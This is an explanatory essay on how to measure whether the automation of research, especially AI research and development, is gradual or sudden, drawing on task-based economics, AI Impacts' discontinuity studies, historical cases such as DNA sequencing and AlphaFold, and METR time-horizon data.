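# Is the Automation of Research Gradual or Sudden, and How Much Has Already Been Automated?

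## What counts as automated research, and what counts as a jump

The automation of research is the transfer of scientific and engineering work from people to software and machines. It began long before artificial intelligence (AI), but most of today's argument is about AI research and development, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. AI systems can also be used to do this work. If they one day design and build their own, more capable successors (recursive self-improvement), each generation could speed up the next. The leading companies openly aim to automate AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

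People disagree about how much research has already been automated and whether the rest will follow gradually or suddenly. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount comes from how loosely people use the words "automated" and "sudden". For example, a company can truthfully announce that AI writes most of its code while its researchers work as many hours as before, and a model can improve dramatically in a week without changing anyone's job for two years.

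### Four claims about a task

Economists who study automation measure it by task. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Writing experiment code and choosing the next experiment are both tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines can take over some of them without taking over the rest. In Autor's example, airport check-in machines took over boarding passes and seat assignments, while gate agents continued to rebook passengers, using better tools.

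A job can be divided into tasks more or less finely. The standard list for the United States is O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that this list is too coarse for AI research. The first task under "Computer and Information Research Scientists" is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything such a person does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks, splitting a task wherever machines might plausibly take over its parts at very different times.

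One task on that list is watching a training run (the long computation in which an AI model learns from data) and catching faults. "AI has automated this" can mean that AI is able to do it, that people use AI for it, that AI does most of it while a person supervises, or that AI does it alone. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

The weakest claim is exposure, an estimate that AI could do a task or speed it up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. The best-known study, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), had human annotators and GPT-4 judge which tasks in O*NET a language model could help a person finish in half the time or less, at equal quality. It estimated that about 15% of US work tasks met this standard with a language model alone, and 47 to 56% with added software built on such models. The study did not separate help from replacement,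 and it warned that technical feasibility guarantees neither higher productivity nor automation. But people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of the job disappearing, Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) calls exposure scores black boxes, because annotators give each task a score without showing how they reached it.

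Actual use is much lower than exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, compared the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues with work-related traffic on Anthropic's model Claude. Under those ratings, 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are within reach of language models, but the Claude traffic covered only 33%. One task with the top exposure rating, authorising drug refills, did not appear in the traffic at all. The 33% leaves out people who use other companies' models, so it probably understates total use, and the exposure ratings date from early 2023. Still, the gap is too large to treat the two figures as interchangeable. Such gaps are not unique to AI. Autor notes that Nissan used robots extensively in its Japanese factories but far more sparingly in India, where the technology was the same but labour was cheap.

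The last two claims differ in who is responsible for the result. They correspond to levels 4 and 5 on Epoch AI's 0 to 5 scale of automation. AI "leads" at level 4 while a person supervises and approves, and little or no human involvement remains at level 5. A company that requires a person's signature can keep a task at level 4 long after the AI has become reliable. For that reason, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do without human approval.

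### One project, many automated shares

The automated share is the fraction of research work that machines do. It is not a single number, as a hypothetical project shows.

A hypothetical research project takes a person 100 hours: 50 for coding, 20 for monitoring runs, 15 for writing, 10 for choosing experiments and 5 for approvals. A machine then takes over the coding and monitoring, which are 40% of the tasks (two of five) but 70% of the original hours. The person's timesheet now shows only the 30 hours she spends on writing, choosing experiments and approvals, so if a survey asked which of her current tasks a machine does, she would answer "none".

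Other reasonable ways of counting give different numbers. Massenkoff and McCrory give full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use in which AI assists a person. If AI only assisted with the coding, the same project would score 45%. Dividing coding into five tasks (drafting, testing, debugging and so on) would raise the count to six tasks out of nine without any change in the work. If we count by cost, and the person costs $100 an hour and the machine $500 for the whole job, the machine accounts for only 14% of the new, smaller bill because it is cheap.

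| Basis of the count | Machine's part | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the person's new timesheet | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Cost of the project afterwards | $500 of $3,500 | 14% |
| Original tasks | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Former hours, assisted coding at half weight | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Tasks, with coding split into five | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Former hours | 70 of 100 | 70% |

Output is even harder to divide between the machine and the person. The result requires both the code and a choice of experiment, so one could credit all of it to either. How much faster the project goes is a separate question that depends heavily on the remaining 30 hours.

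The best count depends on the question. The hours that tasks used to take are better for estimating how much labour machines have replaced, while the hours people work now are better for describing what they currently do. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures for AI companies, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. They argue that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's faults. For instance, computing's share of spending rises when machines replace staff, but also when a company buys more chips for larger training runs.

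### The moving denominator

The project's list of tasks will also change. Chan and colleagues expect people to shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. Suppose the person now spends 10 hours checking the machine's code, which adds a sixth task to the list. The machine still does the same two tasks, but its share of tasks falls from 40% to 33%.

Over decades this effect becomes large. Autor writes that new tasks usually go first to people, who can improvise when something unexpected happens, and then to machines once people have reduced the tasks to a procedure. Jobs therefore lose old tasks to machines while gaining new ones. Autor warns that researchers who rely on a fixed description of each occupation will systematically understate how much work has moved from people to machines.

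*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures the gains for the American economy as a whole. It compares successive editions of the index that Census Bureau staff use to classify people's descriptions of their jobs, and picks out the titles that were new in each decade. "Technician, fingernail" was added in the 2000 edition and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in the 2018 edition. Autor and colleagues estimate that most current employment is in specialties that did not exist as titles in 1940. They acknowledge that a new title is weaker evidence than it looks, since it often marks new expertise in an old activity or a niche that has grown.

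New tasks do not necessarily replace the ones that are automated. Restrepo (2025) and his co-authors treat automating old tasks and creating new ones as separate kinds of technical change, and the patent record in *New Frontiers* supports this distinction. Inventions that improve what an occupation produces predicted new job titles, but inventions that replace its tasks did not. Autor and colleagues also find signs that the job-eroding effect of automation has grown stronger over the past four decades while the opposing effect has not, though they consider their measures too rough for a firm conclusion.

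The measured share of research that has been automated depends on which list of tasks it is measured against. Suppose that in every decade machines take over a fifth of the hours on the current list, spread evenly over old and new tasks, and people fill the freed time with new work. Someone who measures each decade's automation against the list at the start of that decade will get 20% every time, and may well conclude that little is happening. Measured against the original list, the automated share is 20% after one decade, 36% after two and 67% after five. Someone who looks only at the tasks people do today will find no automation at any date.

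One remedy is to fix the list of tasks. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020 and asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of them to AI that could automate all of them. A fixed list can go out of date, however, as research changes. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key findings. Human researchers need the memo, but AI systems might drop it if they can share results in some other way, and a fixed list would still count it as work to be automated. There may be no good way around this, except to give the list's date along with the share automated.

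### Three things that can jump

How well machines do a task, the share of work that is automated and the pace of results follow three different curves. For example, a laboratory that repeats the 100-hour project could have a queue of finished work because an approvals committee passes only one project at each monthly meeting.

Suppose that in March a new model catches 95% of the faults in training runs, where the previous one caught 30%. The managers do not trust it yet, so they hand over the checking of runs one team at a time over three years. The model's ability has jumped, but the automated share of the work rises gradually, and the laboratory still completes one project a month.

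In a second version of the story, the models improve by a point or two each quarter, with no leaps. One Friday the managers decide that a model will monitor every run from Monday. Monitoring took 20 of the 100 hours, so the automated share rises by 20 points over the weekend, even though the models have gained no new ability. The committee still approves one project a month.

In the final case, the models and the division of labour stay the same, but the committee meets weekly. The laboratory now completes four projects a month until the queue runs out, so the pace of results jumps even though no additional task has been automated.

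The automated share in particular might change abruptly for economic reasons. Automating a task costs money up front, and Imas notes that a firm gains most from automating the last human task in a job, because it saves the whole wage only then. A reader commented on the essay that firms may therefore hold back until a single task is left and then eliminate the job suddenly. The reader deduces this from a model and gives no example.

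Older machines raise the same ambiguity. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, lists several ways to measure the cotton gin: cotton ginnable per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per day by users, the prevalence of gins, and the value of cotton. The first measures ability, the second output and the third adoption, so a sharp break in one doesn't show whether the others also changed sharply.

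### The size of a jump

Whichever curve is at issue, someone has to say how big a step must be to count. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* offers the most usable rule. A discontinuity is a step that puts a measure well ahead of its earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of past progress gained at once:

size = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

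In an example from AI Impacts, a measure that had been rising by 2 a year stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports discontinuities of at least ten years and calls those of a hundred years or more large. By this method, if the automated share of research had been rising by 2 points a year and then went from 10% to 40% in a single year, the discontinuity would be 14 years. If progress stalls for a century and then catches up with its old trend, the discontinuity is zero.

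The rule leaves room for judgement, especially about the shape of the trend. Suppose the longest task that a model can complete was half an hour two years ago, one hour last year, and is eight hours now. If the earlier trend was a steady gain of half an hour a year, the latest gain equals 14 years of progress, a discontinuity of 13 years. If the trend was a doubling every year, the latest gain equals three years of progress, a discontinuity of only 2 years, well short of the threshold. Two earlier data points are too few to show which trend is right. In ambiguous cases AI Impacts leans towards the exponential trend, which makes jumps harder to find in anything that grows quickly.

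An automated share can't exceed 100%. A share at 60% and rising by 5 points a year has only eight years of progress left, so even complete automation tomorrow would fail the ten-year test. Measures that start from zero have the opposite problem. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside. The first time AI does a research task alone is the same kind of case. To call it a jump, we would want to see a break in a broader measure that people were already tracking.

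Real jumps vary enormously in size. The same page shows one in computer chess in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. Nuclear weapons were equal to about 6,000 years of earlier progress in the effectiveness of explosives, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) lists ten events that clearly gained more than a century of progress on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The researchers searched for suspected jumps, so the collection overstates how common they are.

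Progress can also be steep without any jumps. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Davidson's model, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. In the essay, Davidson forecasts that getting from the 20% mark to the 100% mark will take about three years. AI Impacts similarly argues that when AI speeds up its own development, there is strictly no discontinuity if each step is only a little faster than the last, however quickly the whole process finishes.

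## How machines took over research work before language models

Researchers were handing work to machines long before language models existed. They automated routine calculation first, then parts of mathematical proof, and later DNA sequencing, some laboratory experiments and the prediction of protein structures. Machines took over these tasks at very different speeds, and the effects on the people who had done them also varied.

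### The computing rooms

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* (2005) traces the job back to the eighteenth century. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of a very large set of mathematical tables like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into step-by-step instructions, and several dozen workers did little but add and subtract. People had therefore separated routine arithmetic from the rest of mathematics about 150 years before electronic machines could do that arithmetic.

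The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the American agency that became NASA in 1958, set up a computing room at its Langley laboratory in 1935 with five women. They took over work that engineers had been doing themselves. They read measurements from wind-tunnel tests, worked through the formulas with slide rules and desk calculators, and plotted the results. The computing staff grew many times over during the Second World War.

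In 1946 the US Army unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer that could calculate a shell's path in about 30 seconds. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours. But ENIAC was a single machine, and preparing it for a new problem could take days. Langley adopted electronic computers gradually, mostly in the 1950s. As late as 1962, the astronaut John Glenn wanted Katherine Johnson, who had joined Langley as a human computer in 1953, to check by hand the electronic computer's figures for his orbit before he flew.

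Machines took roughly two decades to replace human computers in almost all routine arithmetic. The occupation disappeared, but many human computers moved to jobs that the machines had created. The six women who first programmed ENIAC had been human computers. Dorothy Vaughan, who ran Langley's segregated computing unit for Black women, learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to her colleagues.

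### The four-colour theorem

In 1852, Francis Guthrie asked whether any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove that it can.

Appel and Haken's argument supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest one. They drew up a list of small arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then had to show that it can't contain any of them, because a map that did could always be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five colours. If both parts hold, no map needs five colours. They did the first part largely by hand. The second required checking more than 1,800 arrangements, some with a vast number of possible colourings, and took over a thousand hours of computer time.

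Heinrich Heesch and Karl Dürre had begun using a computer for this kind of check in the mid-1960s, so computers took over nearly all of one task in about a decade. People still designed the proof, and much of their later work was further checking, because no one could verify the computer's part by reading it. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues produced a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which also relied on a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a program verified every logical step.

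It's hard to call the result a jump in the output of mathematics, even though it came all at once after 124 years, because a single theorem has no earlier trend to compare it with. Most mathematicians went on proving theorems by hand.

### DNA sequencing

The best numbers come from DNA sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical "letters", or bases, in a genome. In the mid-1980s people still read the bases off gels by eye. Within about a year, planners raised their estimates of the labour needed to sequence the first human genome from hundreds of person-years to tens of thousands. Automatic sequencers arrived in the late 1980s. By 2004, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, 100 machines could produce a good draft of a human-sized genome in three to four months. Machines were therefore already doing most of the reading before the price of sequencing collapsed.

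In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the cost per genome in each reporting period at the sequencing centres that NHGRI funds. Between September 2001 and October 2007, the cost halved about every 20 months. The centres then replaced their Sanger sequencing instruments, which read fragments of 500 to 600 bases, with instruments that read far shorter fragments in enormous numbers at once. Over the next two years, the cost fell a hundredfold. The last column below shows how many years ahead of the 2001–2007 trend each figure was.

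| Date | Cost per genome | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | – |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | 0 |
| April 2008 | $1,352,982 | 3.4 |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | 6.1 |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | 8.9 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 12.0 |
| May 2022 | $562 | 7.6 |

The break in January 2008 fails AI Impacts' ten-year test for a discontinuity, although NHGRI describes it as "sudden and profound" and it looks that way on a graph. The centres reported every three months, and from 2007 to 2011 no report was even two years ahead of the level projected from the previous one. The 12-year lead built up over sixteen reports. Someone who had only the figures for 2007 and 2011 would have recorded a 12-year discontinuity, so the verdict depends partly on how often people measure the cost. It seems more accurate to say that progress sped up sharply for four years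 and then slowed. After October 2011 the cost halved only about every 2.8 years, more slowly than before the break.

The size of the fall also depends on the unit. The estimated cost per genome is the cost of raw sequence multiplied by the length of the genome and by the number of times a laboratory has to read each position. The new instruments read shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together, so the number of reads per position rose from 6 with the old instruments to 30 with most of the new ones. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million bases of raw sequence fell 26-fold, while the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold.

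Neither figure covers all of the work. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* excludes quality control, managing individual projects and most of the analysis, including interpreting the results. By about 2011 a laboratory could sequence a person's genome in under two weeks, but working out what the sequence meant could still take months.

As sequencing became cheaper, the centres took on more work. NHGRI's sequencing budget fell by about 70% from its peak in 2002 to 2020, while the cost of a genome fell by more than 99.99%. Researchers sequenced chickens, honeybees, sea urchins and gut microbes, then tumours and the genomes of large numbers of people to find variants that contribute to common diseases. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that human projects made up most of the centres' output only from 2009. Tracking costs helped the institute decide which projects to attempt, so cheaper sequencing changed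 which questions researchers studied as well as how quickly they could answer them.

### Adam, the robot scientist

Adam, a robot built at Aberystwyth University in Wales, chose experiments as well as running them, whereas a sequencer only carries out measurements that a person has chosen. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam's search for the unidentified genes responsible for some chemical reactions in yeast.

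Adam's software proposed a gene that might be responsible for a reaction and predicted how yeast would grow without that gene. The robot took frozen yeast strains lacking the gene, grew them with and without particular nutrients, measured their growth and compared the result with the prediction. It could start more than a thousand such experiments a day. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence. For one of the enzymes, people ran direct chemical tests on the products of three genes, and the results agreed with Adam's conclusions.

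For this one kind of experiment, the machine did nearly the whole cycle, from hypothesis to interpretation. King's group had published the idea of a robot scientist in 2004, about five years before the system worked. But researchers had first built a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and written the software that generated hypotheses from it. A technician had to supply materials and remove waste, and King and colleagues advised keeping one nearby because the system was "brittle". Six of the 20 hypotheses already had strong support in the literature that Adam's incomplete database had missed. King and colleagues call the new knowledge modest but not trivial.

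Adam was one prototype working on one kind of question, and any effect it had on how much of biology is automated is hard to find. The University of Cambridge reports that its researchers, who helped build the yeast model, went on to study why human scientists had failed to connect those genes to the enzymes. The team's next robot, Eve, was to search for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases, work that continues in today's automated laboratories.

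### AlphaFold

A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs will bind to it. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that finding that shape traditionally took months or even years of costly experiments. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shape, along with predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins. About a year later, its free database held predictions for some 200 million proteins.

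By simple count, almost all protein structures now come from machine predictions. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examined 245,396 experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such results. There are 200 million predicted structures, or about 800 for each of those experimental ones. Predicted and experimental structures aren't equivalent, because the reliability of a prediction varies between proteins and even within one protein. Still, probably few research tasks have gained so much machine output so quickly.

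Hill and Stein (2026) find that researchers still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold. Nearly five years after its release, AlphaFold had added a great deal of machine work but removed little human work.

Some evidence suggests that experimenters changed what they worked on. Sun and colleagues find that a long decline in the study of novel proteins halted after the release. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the research organisation Innovation Growth Lab in which scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. The overall total could still have stayed flat if researchers moved from familiar proteins to new ones. The users may also have been unusually productive already. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which studied 5 million publications, patents and other records, describes its results as associations.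 The field-wide total is the better guide to whether experimental work has shrunk, and it has not fallen so far.

### Sharp changes inside slow ones

Automation commonly changed a narrow task greatly and fairly quickly, while the work around it changed much more slowly. ENIAC calculated a trajectory thousands of times faster than a person, but the computing rooms remained for years. AlphaFold predicted more structures in a year than experimenters had determined in half a century, and the experimenters continued at the same rate. This was partly because people still had to do the surrounding tasks. Researchers also wanted more results when they became cheaper, as happened with sequencing.

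The pattern fits some cases less well than others. Sequencing is a partial exception, because much of the work around it also changed within a few years. Adam led to hardly any observable change outside the laboratory that built it. Slow change can still be complete, as it was for the human computers, whose occupation disappeared.

The choice of cases also favors sudden changes. People remember ENIAC and AlphaFold because something dramatic happened on a particular date. Research has surely changed through gradual improvements in statistical software and literature searches too, but those have no famous date and rarely appear in such histories. Five well-known examples can show that a sharp change in one task need not produce a sharp change in research as a whole, but not how often that happens.

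### Automation across American jobs, 1999 to 2019

If most sudden changes are confined to narrow tasks, a broad measure of automation should change slowly. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for a sudden change across the whole American workforce, while many commentators were predicting that AI would soon cause huge job losses. They used 1,505 expert reports from O*NET on how automated 832 kinds of job were between 1999 and 2019. They then tested pay, number of workers, two published scores of vulnerability to future automation, and 251 other job features as predictors of these ratings.

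Pay, employment and the vulnerability scores explained about 15% of the variation in the ratings. The 25 best job features explained about 55%, and adding the other factors to them explained little more. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of work, which seems more typical of factories than of AI. Neither the average rating nor the features that predicted automation changed over the twenty years. Jobs that became more automated showed no general change in pay or employment. Scholl and Hanson concluded that there was no sign of an automation revolution yet. A note added in May 2025 to Hanson's *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020) reports that five more years of data change little.

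The flat average is useful evidence against a sudden change in most jobs, but it is less convincing than it looks, because someone who called a spreadsheet "automation" in 1999 might regard it as ordinary work in 2019. Hanson (2019), in *Automation*, quotes the paper's warning that automation may have increased greatly if raters' standards drifted in this way. Over the same period, jobs also acquired more of the features that go with automation, enough to raise the expected rating by about a third of a standard deviation, which makes the stable ratings a little suspicious.

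Ratings of existing jobs can also miss tasks that machines took over years ago, as the timesheet did in the earlier example. If machines eliminate an occupation entirely, nobody is left to rate it. A survey of this kind in 1970 would have found no human computers, so it might have missed one of the most complete takeovers in the history of research. The data are also sparse, with fewer than two reports per job on average. Because they cover all kinds of work, the overall average could easily hide a rapid change confined to research.

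### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for jumps in particular technologies. Its researchers collected suspected cases from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. They then chose measures they could find historical data for. This produced 21 case studies and 38 trends, on subjects from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

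AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Many of the 39 were in records so sparse or erratic that a large deviation meant little. Only 14 were both that large and clearly outside the previous trend, and these came from the ten events mentioned above.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is one of the clearest discontinuities. Passenger ships had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, and the best averaged around 26 knots. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies the record had been rising by a little over a fifth of a knot a year.

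Aeroplanes themselves made no such leap in 1919. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a crossing required about 1,600 miles. Their speed and range improved for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record. Once they could fly far enough, the record reflected all their gains in speed at once.

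Whether progress looks like a jump can depend on how it is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear matching gain in explosive power per dollar. The assumed shape of the trend also matters. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth was accelerating towards a limit, as the data for warships suggest.

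In the collection, 11 of the 16 trends in single product features, such as size, contained a discontinuity of at least a hundred years, compared with none of the six trends that approximated how well a product did its job. The groups are small and the classification is loose, but one would expect this difference if improving one feature often makes another worse or runs into limits elsewhere.

The study provides several base rates for large, clear jumps. About 32% of the trends contained at least one. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance in a decade. These jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. This last figure may be more relevant for a technology that is advancing quickly, since such a technology can make a century's worth of ordinary progress in a few years.

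AI Impacts deliberately searched for jumps, so it treats the frequencies it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But some of its searches covered only short periods and could have missed jumps, so the frequencies could also be too low. Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten main events. She also found that 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If that link holds up, a jump is a sign that faster progress will follow.

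These base rates apply to what technologies could do or produce. None of the 38 trends measures the share of research work done by machines, so the study gives no base rate for jumps in that share.

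## Whether AI learns tasks suddenly or by degrees

Researchers can test successive AI models to see how their abilities grow, which gives more direct evidence than the history of other technologies. Two large sets of results appear to conflict. In one, models improve gradually on both short and long tasks. In the other, models go from mostly failing at tasks of a given length to mostly succeeding in two or three years. The apparent conflict depends on how quickly a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

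### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) named the two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks within a short time. In a rising tide, AI improves continuously across a broad range of tasks, which can still happen fast enough to disrupt people's working lives.

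In the argument that AI learns tasks in waves, a long task is a chain of steps, and one serious error ruins the result. If every step has the same risk of error, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model then does well on tasks up to a certain length and badly on longer ones, and each better model can do a new group of longer tasks.

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, tested this on tasks from O*NET. GPT-4 selected the tasks on which a language model might save a person at least 10% of their time, and GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of each. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 produced answers of up to 700 words. People with experience in the occupation then rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. The July 2026 revision of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

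The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9. Answers that scored 1 to 3 were not useful, and those that scored 4 to 6 needed editing. A 7 meant that the answer was minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits. An 8 matched the work of an average employee, and a 9 was better than that. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

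Task length made little difference. Starting from a success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowered the chance of a sufficient answer by only about 6.6 percentage points. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Computing and scientific jobs fit the same pattern, with slightly lower average success rates of about 55%.

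The same kind of result can sound much more dramatic when expressed as task length. In the April version of the study, Mertens and colleagues reported that over those five quarters, the length of task at which the best models succeeded 50% of the time rose from three to four hours to a week. Success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a gain of 8 to 11 percentage points a year was enough to produce this increase. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a fixed task length.

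The April version used just over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. The extra data in the July revision hardly changed the shape of the curve, but the estimated doubling time of feasible task length fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, which shows how sensitive that estimate is. In April, Mertens and colleagues expected success rates of 80 to 95% on most of these tasks by 2029, and in July they expected 88 to 97% by 2030, or 78 to 91% for work better than an average employee's.

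Mertens and colleagues treat these projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in hardware and algorithms may slow. The projections also assume that someone gives the model all the information it needs. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading a success rate as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

The test may have flattened the curve. The computing and mathematical tasks in the sample would take a person about 20 hours on average, but the models answered in at most 700 words, and raters judged the answers by reading them. Some errors appear only when people use the work, and long tasks probably contain more of them. Mertens and colleagues point out that a word limit should, if anything, hurt answers to long tasks more and make the curve steeper. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address errors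 that raters can't detect by reading.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known evidence for a steeper curve. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so it measures the task's difficulty, not how long an AI system can work alone. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

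METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or estimates it where it has no reliable timings. An AI system makes six attempts at each task, with tools for writing and running code. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

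*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. By early 2026 the doubling time for recent models was about 3.5 months according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, and about four months according to other readings of the data.

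The most recent values are very uncertain because models can now do most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take people. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

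The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. A model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons of GPT-4 and o1 are close to opposite ends of the flat range, so the tenfold difference between them probably exaggerates how much ability grew.

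It is harder than the chart suggests to tell whether the horizon's growth is speeding up. The statistical analysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR reports that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the results show almost nothing about AI's effect on work. This seems too strong, because if the human timings were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin's objection is much more damaging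 to the claim that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of an employee's work.

### The slope of the curve

METR's curve links a model's horizon to its chance of completing any particular task:

logit(p) = b × log2(horizon ÷ task length)

Here p is the chance of success, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p). It equals 0 when p is 50%, 1.39 when p is 80%, and −1.39 when p is 20%. The horizon is the task length at which p is 50%. The slope b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length, and it is large for waves and small for tides.

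On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings. The log-odds of success rise by 1.39 between 50% and 80%, so the slope b is 1.39 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.4 per doubling. For a fixed task to go from 20% to 80% success, the log-odds must rise by 2.77. At this slope, that takes about 6.8 doublings of the horizon, or about 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

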